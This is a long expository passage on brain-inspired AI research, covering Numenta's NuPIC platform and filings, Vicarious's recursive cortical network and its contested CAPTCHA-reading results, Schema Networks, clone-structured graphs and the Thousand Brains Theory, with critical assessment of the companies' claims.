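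In September 2023 Numenta launched a platform for running large language models on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose processors. Most such models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many more calculations at once but are expensive and often scarce. Numenta called the platform NuPIC, a name it had previously used for its HTM software, and promoted it as the only one based on the Thousand Brains Theory, Hawkins's later account of the cortex. But the models it ran were other people's deep-learning models. Intel, which makes CPUs and stood to benefit, promoted Numenta's work as a way to speed up deep learning.

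GamesBeat's *Numenta launches brain-based NuPIC* describes processing as "up to 100 times more efficient" in its headline. The gain depends on the model, its sparsity, the processor used for comparison and how much accuracy the user is willing to lose, so the figure should not be taken as a measured speed-up for language models in general. A sparse model might run 100 times faster than a poorly optimised full model on the same CPU and still be slower than a full model on a good GPU.

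Numenta's publicity became bolder when it released a second version in May 2024. Its chief executive, Subutai Ahmad, asked, "Why would anyone want to deploy GPUs anymore?" Numenta (2024) said customers could run hundreds of models on one server, adapt them to their own data and switch between them easily. Those might be good reasons for a business to run smaller models on CPUs, particularly if it already owns the servers, but they don't show that CPUs had become the better choice for language models overall.

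### Numenta in 2026

Numenta is still active but small. A January 2025 press release lists Ahmad as chief executive and puts the number of employees at 20. In the same release, Numenta announced that its Thousand Brains Project, which develops a newer cortex-based system, had become an independent non-profit. Hawkins advises it and, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Launched For Neuroscience Sensorimotor*, remained on Numenta's board. HTM also kept a small following, and people were still discussing learning rules and sparse memory on Numenta's forum in 2025.

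Numenta's recent filings suggest that it wants to sell chip designs as well as software. In May 2025 it applied for another patent on hardware for sparse networks. In September it applied to register the trademark "Structured Minds" for software, computer hardware, integrated circuit designs and an online service for training and running AI models, according to IPQwery. It applied for another trademark, "Apical Intelligence", on 3 April 2026. Gleanmark's *APICAL INTELLIGENCE Trademark* lists a similar range of products, as well as research that uses the principles of the neocortex to advance artificial intelligence. The name presumably refers to the apical dendrites that Hawkins and Ahmad had described but left out of their simulation. Neither trademark application establishes that Numenta has a finished product under that name.

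## How Vicarious's recursive cortical network reads an image

While Numenta concentrated on sequences, Dileep George went back to vision. In 2010 he founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix. They began with the senses, particularly vision, because of its role in early childhood, according to Vicarious' *Attempting to Code the Human Brain* (2020). Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed the company in 2010, according to Research Career's *big names boost computer brain builders*. Good Ventures, the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million round in 2012, and Formation 8 led a $40 million round in 2014. VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014) also lists Elon Musk as an investor in the 2014 round. Phoenix promised a computer that thinks like a person, "except it doesn't have to eat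 or sleep" (The Washington Times, 2014). He told Fortune (2015) that its successors might clean up the Fukushima reactor or build infrastructure on Mars.

Vicarious's technical claim was close to Mountcastle's. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Phoenix described the brain as "a simple, replicated circuit" and said his company's software was also built from repeated elements. George argued that an algorithm that could solve vision in general would be "a general AI system". The founders were more careful about dates than Hawkins had been in interviews, and Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full artificial intelligence before 2028.

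George and eleven colleagues described Vicarious's recursive cortical network, or RCN, in *Science* in October 2017. They used it to read CAPTCHAs, the images of distorted letters that websites showed visitors to keep programs out. RCN is a generative model, meaning it contains a description of how images are formed and recognises a new image by finding the causes that best explain it. Unlike the first HTM, it can use predictions from its higher levels to correct its first guess.

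### How the model composes a letter

RCN is easiest to understand by following how it draws a letter. At the top, a node represents the whole letter and is either on or off. Switching it on activates certain parts, such as corners, and each part activates smaller ones, down to short line segments at particular angles. *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (George, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a rectangle, which breaks down into corners and then into lines. Different objects can share parts.

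To read distorted text, RCN has to recognize a letter even when its parts have shifted. It therefore puts a pool between each feature and each of its parts. The pool contains several versions of the part in slightly different positions, and the model picks one of them. Convolutional networks also use pooling to tolerate small shifts.

If each pool chose independently, the parts of a letter could drift away from one another. RCN limits this with lateral connections, which link neighbouring pools and make some pairs of choices more compatible than others. Suppose five short segments make up a horizontal stroke, and each pool lets its segment move up or down by as much as 3 pixels. With 7 possible positions per segment, independent pools would allow 7⁵ = 16,807 arrangements, most of them scattered dashes. If neighbouring segments can differ by at most 1 pixel, only 421 arrangements remain. The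 whole stroke can still move 3 pixels either way, and it can slope or bend, but it can't break into scattered dashes. Lateral connections therefore let RCN tolerate large distortions without accepting almost any shape as an A.

How a stroke continues also depends on the shape it belongs to. A short horizontal segment should curve away at the top of an O but run straight along the top of a T. RCN handles such cases by keeping separate copies of a feature and its lateral connections.

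These contours describe only shape. A separate part of the model, the surface, is a grid of patches with colours or textures. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them, in which case they can differ sharply. A model with this division should recognise a banana made of blankets, one of George's examples, because the unusual material doesn't change the outline. But Amin notes in *Recursive Cortical Network*, a 2021 explanation of the code that Vicarious released, that RCN modelled only shape at that point and had no upward pass for colour and texture.

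### From edges to a complete reading

Recognition reverses the drawing process. RCN looks for the combination h of letters, parts and positions that is most probable given the image:

h* = argmax P(image | h) · P(h).

The first factor is how well h would account for the image. The second is how plausible h was beforehand, which includes whether its contours are continuous. There are too many combinations to check one by one. The lateral connections also form loops, and no efficient method guarantees even an approximately correct answer for a network with loops. George and his colleagues used belief propagation anyway, because it often works well in practice.

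The upward pass starts with filters, usually 16, that each respond to edges at a different angle. According to a Vicarious patent, *Method and apparatus for recognizing objects visually using a recursive cortical network* (2016), active features then select the pools that contain them, and those pools raise the probability of larger features, up to whole letters. To make this fast, the released code cuts enough lateral connections to remove all the loops, then solves the simplified problem exactly. Because letters then have fewer constraints to satisfy, they tend to score too well, and the resulting list of candidates includes some wrong ones.

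The downward pass takes the best candidates, restores the missing connections and checks each letter against the image in detail. The pools now exchange messages repeatedly. In the 2018 paper's circuit version, the score of position i in a pool with one neighbour is roughly

score(i) = u(i) + max v(j), over the positions j compatible with i.

Here u(i) is the support from the image and v(j) is the support for position j in the neighbouring pool. Both are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. RCN can therefore keep a segment with weak support if the segment continues a strong neighbouring contour, which helps when noise or another object hides part of a letter. The pass also identifies which edges belong to each letter, so RCN separates letters while it recognises them.

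A candidate can pass this check and still be wrong, because its edges may belong to another letter. RCN therefore needs a final step that compares whole sets of letters and picks the set that best explains the image. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, there is less reason to believe in a competing cause, an effect statisticians call "explaining away."

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the right leg of an A crosses the stem of a B. The A has 10 edge pieces and the B has 13, and they share one at the crossing, so the image contains 22. The upward pass might propose A, B, P and D. It includes D because the outline of a B roughly matches that of a D if each piece can shift on its own. The downward pass rejects D because the image has a notch where the right side of a D should be one smooth curve. But it can't reject P, because the stem and upper loop of the B form a perfect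 P, with all 9 of its pieces present.

At this point RCN compares the probabilities of different sets of letters. A simplified version would give each set one point for every piece it explains and subtract three for every letter it uses, since extra letters make an explanation less plausible.

| Letters in the set | Pieces explained | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 13 | 3 | 10 |
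| A and P | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| A and B | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| A, B and P | 22 | 9 | 13 |

Reading the image as A and P leaves the lower loop of the B unexplained. Adding P to the reading A and B explains nothing more and adds a three-point penalty. The B therefore explains away the P, even though the P matched the image perfectly.

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) shows a CAPTCHA in which one stretch looks like an "m" on its own, but "un" fits better once the program takes the surrounding letters into account. A system that moved only upwards would have settled on the "m". RCN goes up and down several times, testing partial explanations before it settles on one for the whole image.

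### Learning from a few clean letters

RCN learns by turning a training image into a graph of edges, without backpropagation. According to Amin, the released code passes the image through the edge filters, keeps one edge, and suppresses all the others within a radius of 3 pixels. It repeats this until it has a short list of edges, each with an angle, a row and a column. Then it links pairs of edges, starting with the closest. The resulting graph resembles the letter. No step measures how badly the whole system misread an image, so RCN avoids the credit assignment problem much as the first HTM did.

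The training images can be very simple. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review, contrasts the clean letters from representative fonts used to train RCN with the large sets of distorted examples that convolutional networks need to break CAPTCHAs. RCN also trains on one letter at a time. It doesn't need images of overlapping letters, such as an A over a B, because the final step can combine any letters it has learned.

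Ecosyste.ms' *Reference implementation of a two-level RCN model* lists results for handwritten digits that come with the code. With 100 training images, or about ten per digit, the program got about 90% right. That figure is very imprecise because the test used only 20 images, so it reflects just two mistakes. With 1,000 training images, the program got about 97.7% right on the standard set of 10,000. For reading text in photographs, Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) claims that RCN was 300 times as data-efficient as its competitors.

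RCN needed so little data partly because its designers had already supplied a lot of knowledge. Vicarious calls this "scaffolding". By hand, they built in:

- the edge filters and their angles
- the separation of contours from surfaces, and of objects from their background
- the alternation of features and pools, and how far a pool lets its part move
- the lateral connections between pools, and how much neighbouring choices can differ
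- the order in which messages travel through the model
- the requirement that the chosen letters explain the image jointly

The program only had to learn from the examples where each letter's edges are and how they connect. Even choosing representative fonts gives the program some information about the test.

This is a sensible way to build a program that reads distorted letters, but its assumptions are less suitable for other images. Amin points out that real images are rarely as clean as RCN's training examples, and that the size of the pools is hard to get right for everyday objects. The program fails on a chair that looks different from the one it learned if the pools are too rigid, and detects chairs that aren't there if they are too flexible.

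### Why Vicarious borrowed from the brain

George and his colleagues defend this built-in knowledge by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method can be efficient at every problem. A method learns quickly only if its assumptions, which researchers call inductive biases, suit the problem. Too many of these biases would make a system narrow, so the task is to find a "Goldilocks" set, specific enough for fast learning but general enough for everything people do well. The human brain has such a set, so they think it is the obvious place to look.

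George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, also answers the objection that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He imagines a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down a mathematical objective for flight, and ends up with a catapult, which is useful and can beat flying for some purposes but isn't flight. He thought deep learning was in a similar position. He also didn't expect simulating evolution without built-in assumptions to be a shortcut, because real evolution took millions of years even though it worked with cells and proteins that already obeyed the physics of the world.

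The brain has countless features, and most of them might be accidents of biology. George and colleagues therefore suggest a test they call triangulation. A feature is worth copying if it matches some regularity in the world and also makes learning or inference more efficient in a program. For the separation of contours and surfaces, they cite mathematical work on signals made of smooth regions with sharp boundaries. In the simplest case, a picture with one boundary is

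f(y, x) = 1 if x ≤ b(y), and 0 otherwise,

where b is a smooth curve. All the information is in the curve, which has one dimension fewer than the picture. The same description applies to video and speech, so they argue that the cortex may use the principle well beyond vision. They also point to QR codes, which people find very hard to remember. A convolutional network can learn to classify such patterns, but they aren't made of smooth regions with continuous outlines, and a brain that assumes such regions should struggle with them.

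The argument shows that a learning system needs some assumptions, but not how many it needs or that researchers must get them from neuroscience. A convolutional network has assumptions too, such as that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will be useful in the others. George himself wrote that advances in optimisation might make some of RCN's assumptions unnecessary.

### How much of RCN came from the cortex

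George and colleagues list the findings about visual cortex that they considered while developing RCN. They also acknowledge similar ideas from outside neuroscience, so readers can compare the two.

| Choice in RCN | Finding about visual cortex | Similar idea from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contours and surfaces | Some columns in V1 respond to colours and textures, and others to edges | Image processing splits a picture into a "cartoon" and a texture |
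| Lateral connections | Long sideways connections link columns that prefer similar angles | Statisticians commonly assume that signals are smooth |
| Hierarchy of parts | Areas further from the eyes respond to larger and more complex shapes | Complex systems often reuse stable smaller ones |
| Explaining away | Every upward connection has a matching one downwards | Belief propagation does this automatically |
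| Order of messages | Responses to contours and surfaces develop at different speeds | None given |

An engineer who knew nothing about the cortex could probably have arrived at much of this. *Recognizing Overlapping Hand-Printed Characters by Centered-Object Integrated Segmentation and Recognition*, a paper from 1991, explained that a program often can't separate characters before recognising them, because each decision depends on the other. *Image Segmentation and Recognition* recommends scoring every possible way to divide and read a whole string of characters, and comparing the totals only at the end. That is close to RCN's final step, and the argument for it comes from probability theory. Spanier (2018) reviewed the *Science* paper in *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency*, and observes that all the methods that paper builds on date from before 2006.

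*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), which came out seven months before the *Science* paper, takes a different generative approach to reading CAPTCHAs. It starts from a program that generates artificial CAPTCHAs and trains neural networks on its output. The networks read CAPTCHAs about as well as other recent deep-learning systems. They were brittle when the real images differed from the artificial ones, and improving the generator made them more robust. This approach didn't rely on a theory of the cortex, but it required far more training data than a few clean letters.

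The lateral connections are more plausibly cortical. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of feedback and sideways connections in vision, places RCN in a line of models that join up contours by repeatedly applying the same local rules. Work on how people and animals see contours influenced that line of research. The separate copies of each feature and the order of the messages also seem like choices an engineer might not have made without looking at the brain. So neuroscience probably helped Vicarious choose among the many possible generative models, but it did not supply the basic idea of a generative model.

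None of the findings the paper lists is about how the cortex changes its connections when it learns. The procedure that picks edges and links them is ordinary engineering. Even if every row of the table were right, RCN would be a theory of how the visual cortex represents and interprets images, not the cortical algorithm, which is a procedure for learning.

George and his colleagues also used the model to propose how the cortex works. In 2018 they suggested that each cortical column stands for one on-off variable in the model, such as a line at a certain angle in V1 or the letter B in a higher area. Layers 2 and 3 would handle the lateral connections that keep contours continuous. The direct route from one area to the next would carry a fast first guess, and a slower route through the thalamus would carry the version corrected by explaining away. On Brain Inspired's *BI 093 Dileep George*,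 George said that, working back from the model, they found the thalamus was the only place where the explaining-away calculation would fit.

The fit is less impressive because George, with Hawkins, had already fitted a different algorithm to the same layers and to a loop through the thalamus in 2009. Both models also account for the subjective contour effect, an illusion in which people see an edge that isn't there, so explaining it doesn't favor either one. Before either model, Mumford (1991) proposed in *On the computational architecture of the neocortex* that the thalamus helps to settle conflicts between hypotheses.

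RCN makes some predictions that experiments could test. Layers 2 and 3 should contain separate cells for receiving and sending sideways messages. In V1, cells that respond to contours should switch the connections between surface cells on and off by acting on their dendrites. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the proposal further in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (2025) and extended it to neon colour spreading, an illusion in which colour seems to leak beyond the lines that contain it. Their circuit is still theoretical. They derived it by fitting the program's requirements to the known anatomy.

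## The CAPTCHA result and what became of Vicarious

Vicarious announced in October 2013 that it could read CAPTCHAs, but it did not explain how until four years later. In its press release, Vicarious (2013) claimed success rates of "up to 90%" on images from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Security researchers count a CAPTCHA scheme as broken if a program can solve 1% of its images, because the program can keep trying, so 90% was far more than an attacker would need. The company drew much larger conclusions from the result. It headed the release "Vicarious AI Passes First Turing Test", and George said that solving CAPTCHAs in a general way had "required us to understand how the brain does it". Moskovitz, by then a board member, said Vicarious was at the forefront of building "the first truly intelligent machines". Vicarious acknowledged in the release that commercial uses were still many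 years away.

### The doubts in 2013

The claim was hard to evaluate because outsiders had only a video and an online demonstration, and Vicarious had not submitted a paper to any journal, according to Euro Weekly News (2013). Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed, saying that stories about computers breaking CAPTCHAs had appeared every six months since 2003, according to The Independent's *US startup claims to have solved CAPTCHAs in a breakthrough for AI*. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had taught George, told Scientific American that it was "probably a pretty good advance" but that he would need to know more.

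A Gizmodo journalist sent Phoenix and George some CAPTCHAs he had found on the internet, and they ran the program on them over Skype. It read one from PayPal immediately and failed on two others. One of those had Cyrillic letters, which Phoenix said the system hadn't been trained on. The other had alternating patches of black and white, like a chessboard, and lack of training explains that failure less well. The sharp edges in the background could easily confuse a program that finds letters by their outlines. Three images are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the two failures showed that the claim about "modern CAPTCHAs" covered fewer kinds than a reader might assume.

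The founders gave different reasons for withholding the method. George said that writing papers was "very constraining" because it made researchers think a year ahead, and Phoenix said they didn't want to give spammers ideas. The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013) reported that the company had no plans to release its algorithms. When the company did publish in 2017, Phoenix said in Science Friday's *I Am Not A Robot. Or Am I?* (2017) that it had waited to give websites time to switch to other tests. That is a responsible reason for a delay, but it doesn't quite match what the company had said earlier.

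The harshest critic was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. A subscriber to Numenta's mailing list copied his post into a thread called *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’*. LeCun called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He made four objections:

- Breaking CAPTCHAs interested almost nobody except spammers and security researchers.
- It was easy to do well on a dataset you had put together yourself.
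- Recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and deep learning could already do it fairly well.
- Separating and recognising letters at the same time was no breakthrough, since his own group had done it twenty years earlier.

He advised journalists to ignore start-ups that had no results on widely accepted benchmarks, and suggested ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. He also told them to be especially suspicious of names like "Recursive Cortical Network".

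George replied that the program had a 90% "pass rate" on 10,000 images downloaded from reCAPTCHA, Google's service, and he posted the images for anyone to use. This partly answers the second objection, because Google had designed the test. But George called the images a "validation set", a term that usually means data developers consult while adjusting a system, and results on such data tend to overstate its performance. He also said, reasonably, that the letters in LeCun's old demonstration were much easier because they were well separated. He offered less on photographs, saying that the system recognised objects too and promising results on standard benchmarks.

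Hawkins joined the same thread and advised Numenta's followers to under-promise and over-deliver. But he also wrote that in the end there would be only one way to build intelligent machines, and that it would involve hierarchies, continuous learning and sparse distributed representations. "Time is on our side," he added. Ian Danforth, another member of the list, had drawn a different lesson from LeCun's post. He thought Numenta needed replicable results, as good as anyone's, on problems the wider field accepted.

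### What the 2017 paper reported

The *Science* paper, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, finally gave outsiders results to check. RCN read 66.6% of reCAPTCHA images correctly, 64.4% of those from BotDetect, a commercial product, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's, according to WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017). People read 87.4% of reCAPTCHA images correctly, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular ‘I Am Not a Robot’ Tests* (2017), so RCN was right about three quarters as often as a person. People didn't get closer to 100% because some of the images had more than one plausible reading.

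Vicarious's 2013 figure of 90% and its 2017 figure of 66.6% probably measure different things. Vicarious explained in 2017 that the lower scores came from one model, and that it could reach "up to 90%" when it optimised a model for a single style of CAPTCHA. On that account, the 2013 headline gave the best case and the paper gave the general one. However, the Kurzweil Library captioned the company's 2013 chart as showing accuracy per character. A program that gets each letter right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would read a whole eight-letter string correctly only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). George's phrase "pass rate" suggests whole images, so either the caption or the phrase was imprecise, which makes the 2017 figures more reliable.

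The paper compared RCN with a convolutional network trained on reCAPTCHA. The network scored 89.9%, well above RCN and slightly above people, but it needed 2.3 million training images, according to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*. For the same test, RCN learned from five clean examples of each character in the Georgia typeface.

The researchers then widened the spacing between letters. The network's accuracy fell to 38.4% with 15% more space and to 7% with 25% more, changes that people would hardly notice. RCN coped with the wider spacing, as expected of a program with a separate model of each letter. The network had evidently learned more about how reCAPTCHA arranged its strings than about letters.

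This is good evidence of a weakness in that network, but weaker evidence about deep learning in general, because the network had never seen strings with other spacings and adding some to its training data would have been an obvious fix. A similar fix had already worked for the networks in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*. RCN's advantage was that nobody had to anticipate the change in spacing.

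### How much data RCN saved

Press reports said RCN needed anywhere from 300 to 50,000 times less data. The 300-fold figure is for text in photographs, where RCN also beat deep networks on accuracy, according to the paper's abstract. This result is the paper's best evidence against LeCun's criticism, because the test was an established benchmark that Vicarious hadn't designed.

*This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs* gives the figure of 50,000 for CAPTCHAs, which seems to count characters rather than images. If the network's 2.3 million strings had about six letters each, they contained nearly 14 million characters. That is about 53,000 times the 260 characters in a set with five examples of each capital and small letter. Science Friday's claim that RCN used 5,000 times fewer images while at least matching deep learning's accuracy is harder to trace. It can't refer to the reCAPTCHA comparison, where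 the network was far more accurate than RCN, and for text in photographs the paper itself claims only a factor of 300.

These ratios also count every training image the same, however hard it was to obtain, which is misleading for CAPTCHAs. A program can generate each distorted image from a known string, so making millions of labeled examples takes some computing time but no human labeling. Data efficiency matters much more where examples are scarce or expensive, such as when a robot has to handle an unfamiliar object.

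### Beyond CAPTCHAs

The remaining tests were mostly on characters too. Vicarious added noise to the standard handwritten digits or hid parts of them. George and colleagues report that noise of a kind absent from training hurt a convolutional network much more than it hurt RCN. RCN could also recover the hidden edges of overlapping objects and draw new variations of a character after seeing it once. The same model did all of this without retraining for each task, whereas researchers at the time usually built one network to classify images and another to divide them into objects.

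RCN was more than a CAPTCHA breaker. It learned from very few examples, handled changes nobody had prepared it for, and could answer several different questions about an image. But nearly all the evidence came from letters, digits and similar shapes with clear outlines. Vicarious never published a result on ImageNet, the test LeCun had asked for, and everyday objects are harder for RCN than letters because their shapes vary much more. George and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a unified model might do worse on any single task than a system built for it, but they expected unified models to do better in the longer term because they need less data.

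By 2017 the company was interpreting its result more carefully. It quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who held that a program able to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do would need full-scale artificial intelligence, and said that RCN was still far from this. That reading is sensible, but it undercuts the 2013 press release, because if a program can pass the test without general intelligence, the test doesn't require it.

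### What later solvers could do

Deep learning was more accurate almost from the start. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google had built a convolutional network to read house numbers in Street View photographs, the sort of system LeCun had called far more impressive than Vicarious's. Within about six months of the Vicarious announcement, they reported that it could also read reCAPTCHA. *New Cognitive Deep-Learning CAPTCHA* gives its success rate as 99.8%. Google ran reCAPTCHA, so it had plenty of examples, and the network has the weakness that Vicarious later demonstrated. But the result showed by early 2014 that machines could read distorted text without relying on a theory of the cortex.

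RCN's advantage in data lasted a little longer. In late 2018, about a year after the *Science* paper, researchers in Britain and China presented a deep-learning solver that needed only about 500 real CAPTCHAs instead of millions. Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete* describes it as the most effective solver yet, able to defeat the text schemes on most of the world's most popular websites. RCN still needed fewer examples, but the difference no longer mattered much in practice, since one person can label 500 images in an afternoon.

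Text CAPTCHAs are no longer a serious obstacle to machines. Recent measurements are scarce, probably because few researchers think the question is still open. General-purpose models that read handwriting, receipts and street signs can also read a good deal of distorted text, although nobody designed them for it. Many websites have moved to picture puzzles or to judging visitors by their behaviour, and programs now solve several of the newer kinds of test faster than people do. Phoenix said "I think someday" when asked in 2017 whether Vicarious would break the picture tests too.

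### Schema Networks

Vicarious had always described vision as a first step. It next worked on how a machine could learn what causes what, and use that knowledge when the situation changes. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company presented Schema Networks, a system they tested on versions of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

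Deep-learning programs were already very good at Breakout, but they learned which action to take for a given screen. If someone moved the paddle up slightly or put an indestructible wall in the middle, a trained program could fail badly. Schema Networks learn rules about the objects instead. A rule, or schema, lists conditions that together bring about an effect at the next moment. For example, if the ball is moving up and there is a brick directly above it, the brick disappears. Several schemas can produce the same effect, so the prediction for a property y is

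y(t+1) = OR over schemas k of [AND over conditions i in k of xᵢ(t)],

where each xᵢ is true or false. The property becomes true if all the conditions of at least one schema hold. The program looks for a small set of schemas that explains what it has observed. To plan, it works backwards from a reward. A brick has to disappear, so the ball has to reach it, so the paddle has to be under the ball when it comes down.

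Because the rules are about bricks, balls and paddles, they still hold when someone rearranges the game. Kansky and colleagues trained the system on ordinary Breakout and then tested it, without further training, on versions with a raised paddle, an added wall or several balls. It did much better than the deep-learning programs they compared it with, including one designed to carry knowledge from one task to another.

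The main limitation is that the system received a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and properties. Much of the difficulty of learning from images lies in discovering that a certain group of pixels is a ball. A programmer can easily supply the list for Breakout, but in a kitchen, deciding what counts as an object and which of its properties matter would be a large part of the job. The rules were also strictly true or false, which suits a simple game better than a world where the same action can have different results. Vicarious had a vision system that might have supplied the objects, but the published tests didn't use it.

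### Concepts as programs for robots

*Beyond imitation*, a 2019 paper in *Science Robotics* by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George and two colleagues, combined vision and action. They wanted a robot to learn the idea behind a task without copying exact movements. A person showed the system a few pairs of simple pictures, each pair showing a table-top scene before and after a change. For example, the yellow objects might move to the left and the green ones to the right. The system had to work out the rule, then apply it to real objects that looked different and stood in different places.

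It did so by searching for a short program that turned every "before" picture into its "after" picture. The programs used a small set of built-in instructions, such as looking for an object of a certain colour, moving attention to it, or moving the hand. The researchers based these instructions partly on theories of how people use mental imagery. Because the instructions referred to objects rather than joint angles, the same program could run on robots with different arms.

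This approach requires a large search, because 20 possible instructions can form 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, programs of ten steps. The system made the search manageable by solving easy concepts first, identifying which instructions tended to follow one another in the solutions, and trying similar combinations first on harder concepts. It learned most of several hundred concepts this way, and robots carried out a sample of them on a real table.

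It was an impressive demonstration of learning from a handful of examples. But as with RCN, much of the knowledge was built into the design. The researchers had chosen instructions well suited to arranging objects on a table, and the language could not express concepts that needed other actions, such as pouring or folding.

### Warehouse robots and the sale

By this time Vicarious had turned to robots as a business. Phoenix told Science Friday that motors, plastics and sensors had become affordable and yet "nobody owns any robots", which he considered an artificial intelligence problem. The company supplied robots that picked up and packed goods in warehouses and factories, and charged customers for the service. Warehouses were a reasonable place to use a system that needs few examples, since their products change constantly. But the business was much less ambitious than building a computer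 that thinks like a person, and it put Vicarious in competition with many other robotics firms.

In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought the Vicarious business. Reports at the time put the price at about $100 million, less than investors had reportedly invested. Most of the engineering staff went to Intrinsic, while George and a group of researchers joined DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory. Phoenix had expected to demonstrate full artificial intelligence in 2028 at the earliest, six years after the sale, so his forecast was never really tested.

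A sale at that price means that Vicarious never turned its technical lead in learning from small amounts of data into a product that customers clearly preferred. It doesn't prove that the ideas were wrong, because robotics companies fail or sell themselves for many reasons, and DeepMind evidently thought the researchers were worth having.

### George's clone-structured graphs

George's best-known later work, which he began at Vicarious, is about memory and maps. In 2021 he and five colleagues described the clone-structured cognitive graph in *Nature Communications*. It addresses a problem the second HTM also faced, which is that the same observation can mean different things depending on what came before.

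Suppose an animal walks along a corridor of five tiles: green, white, white, white and red. The white tiles look identical, so when the animal is on one, it can't tell which by looking down. The model gives each observation a fixed set of hidden states, called clones, which all produce that observation. After training, each white tile is represented by a different clone of "white". If the animal starts on green and steps right, the model activates the clone for the first white tile. If it starts on an unknown white tile, the three clones are equally likely. If it then steps right and sees white again, it is on the second or third white tile, with probability ½ each. If it sees red instead, it knows where it is.

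For observations x₁ … x_N and actions a₁ … a_{N−1}, the model calculates

P(x₁ … x_N | a₁ … a_{N−1}) = Σ P(z₁) · Πₙ P(zₙ₊₁ | zₙ, aₙ),

where the sum is over all the sequences of hidden states in which each zₙ is a clone of xₙ. Learning means finding the transition probabilities that make the observed walk most likely. The program starts with random values, uses the whole walk to estimate which clone was active at each step, adjusts the transitions to fit, and repeats.

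This is very similar to how the second HTM distinguished C after AB from C after XB. The important difference is that the clone model learns by improving one overall measure, the probability of the entire sequence, so something the animal sees much later can change how the model interprets an earlier tile. George had kept HTM's representation but dropped its requirement that all learning be local.

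Once trained, the model can use its graph to plan routes, including shortcuts it has never taken. If the animal has explored two rooms separately and they share a patch that looks the same, the model can join them into a single map. It reproduces several known types of hippocampal cell, such as those that respond to a place only on the way to a particular destination.

The clone model has some independent support as a theory of the brain. Weinan Sun and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) recorded thousands of cells in the hippocampus of mice as they learned to tell apart two virtual corridors that looked largely the same. At first the cells responded similarly to the matching stretches. Over days of training the responses separated, until each corridor had its own pattern. The clone model reproduced both the end result and the order in which the separation happened better than the other models the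 team tried, including an LSTM. This is better evidence than Hawkins or George had for most of their earlier proposals, but the hippocampus is not part of the neocortex, so it provides little evidence about a cortical algorithm.

As a technology, the clone model has stayed small. It needs a separate state for every observation in every context, so the number of states grows quickly. With 50,000 possible observations, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, and 100 clones of each, the model would have 5 million states and 25 trillion possible transitions. Most of those transitions would never occur, but the model has no built-in way to detect that two words are similar and apply what it has learned about one to the other. At DeepMind, George and his colleagues have used it partly to explain deep learning. In a 2023 paper, they proposed that language models learn a new pattern from a prompt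 in roughly the way a clone-structured graph does, by retrieving a familiar template and filling its slots with new content.

George remains convinced that neuroscience has more to offer. In 2020 he and his colleagues called deep learning "incredibly narrow" because each new task needed its own data and training. That description holds up poorly now that one model can handle many unrelated tasks. They thought general intelligence would need several tools at once, including graphical models, causal reasoning, program search and the gradient-based training used in deep learning, and they did not expect the cortex to supply everything. They admitted that learning complex graphical models was still a significant challenge. In November 2025, the page for *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* on George's website listed his job as "AGI Research at DeepMind".

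## The Thousand Brains Theory and the Monty system

The second HTM could learn the order of notes in a melody, which is the same every time. But the sensations from a finger moving over a cup depend on the finger's route, so a memorised sequence doesn't help when the route changes. To address this, from 2017 Hawkins and his colleagues gave every cortical column information about movement. Hawkins called the result the Thousand Brains Theory because it implies that the cortex holds thousands of separate models of a cup instead of a single one at the top of a hierarchy.

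### Columns that learn whole objects

A column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina. To learn a whole cup, it needs the location of that patch on the cup. The theory therefore gives each column a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. Hawkins took the mechanism from grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. Grid cells track an animal's position in a room by adding up its movements (path integration). Hawkins proposed that similar cells in every column track the sensor's position on an object.

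*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) assigns these jobs to layers. Layer 6 holds the location and updates it with each movement. Layer 4 receives the sensed feature, such as an edge, and links it to the location. Layer 3 pools these pairs and stays constant while the sensor remains on the same object, much like the "name" of a sequence in *On Intelligence*.

One fingertip would need several touches to identify a cup. Columns speed this up by voting. Long sideways connections between their layer 3 cells strengthen the representations of objects that fit what all the columns are sensing. Columns for sight and touch can vote together because both have models of the same cup.

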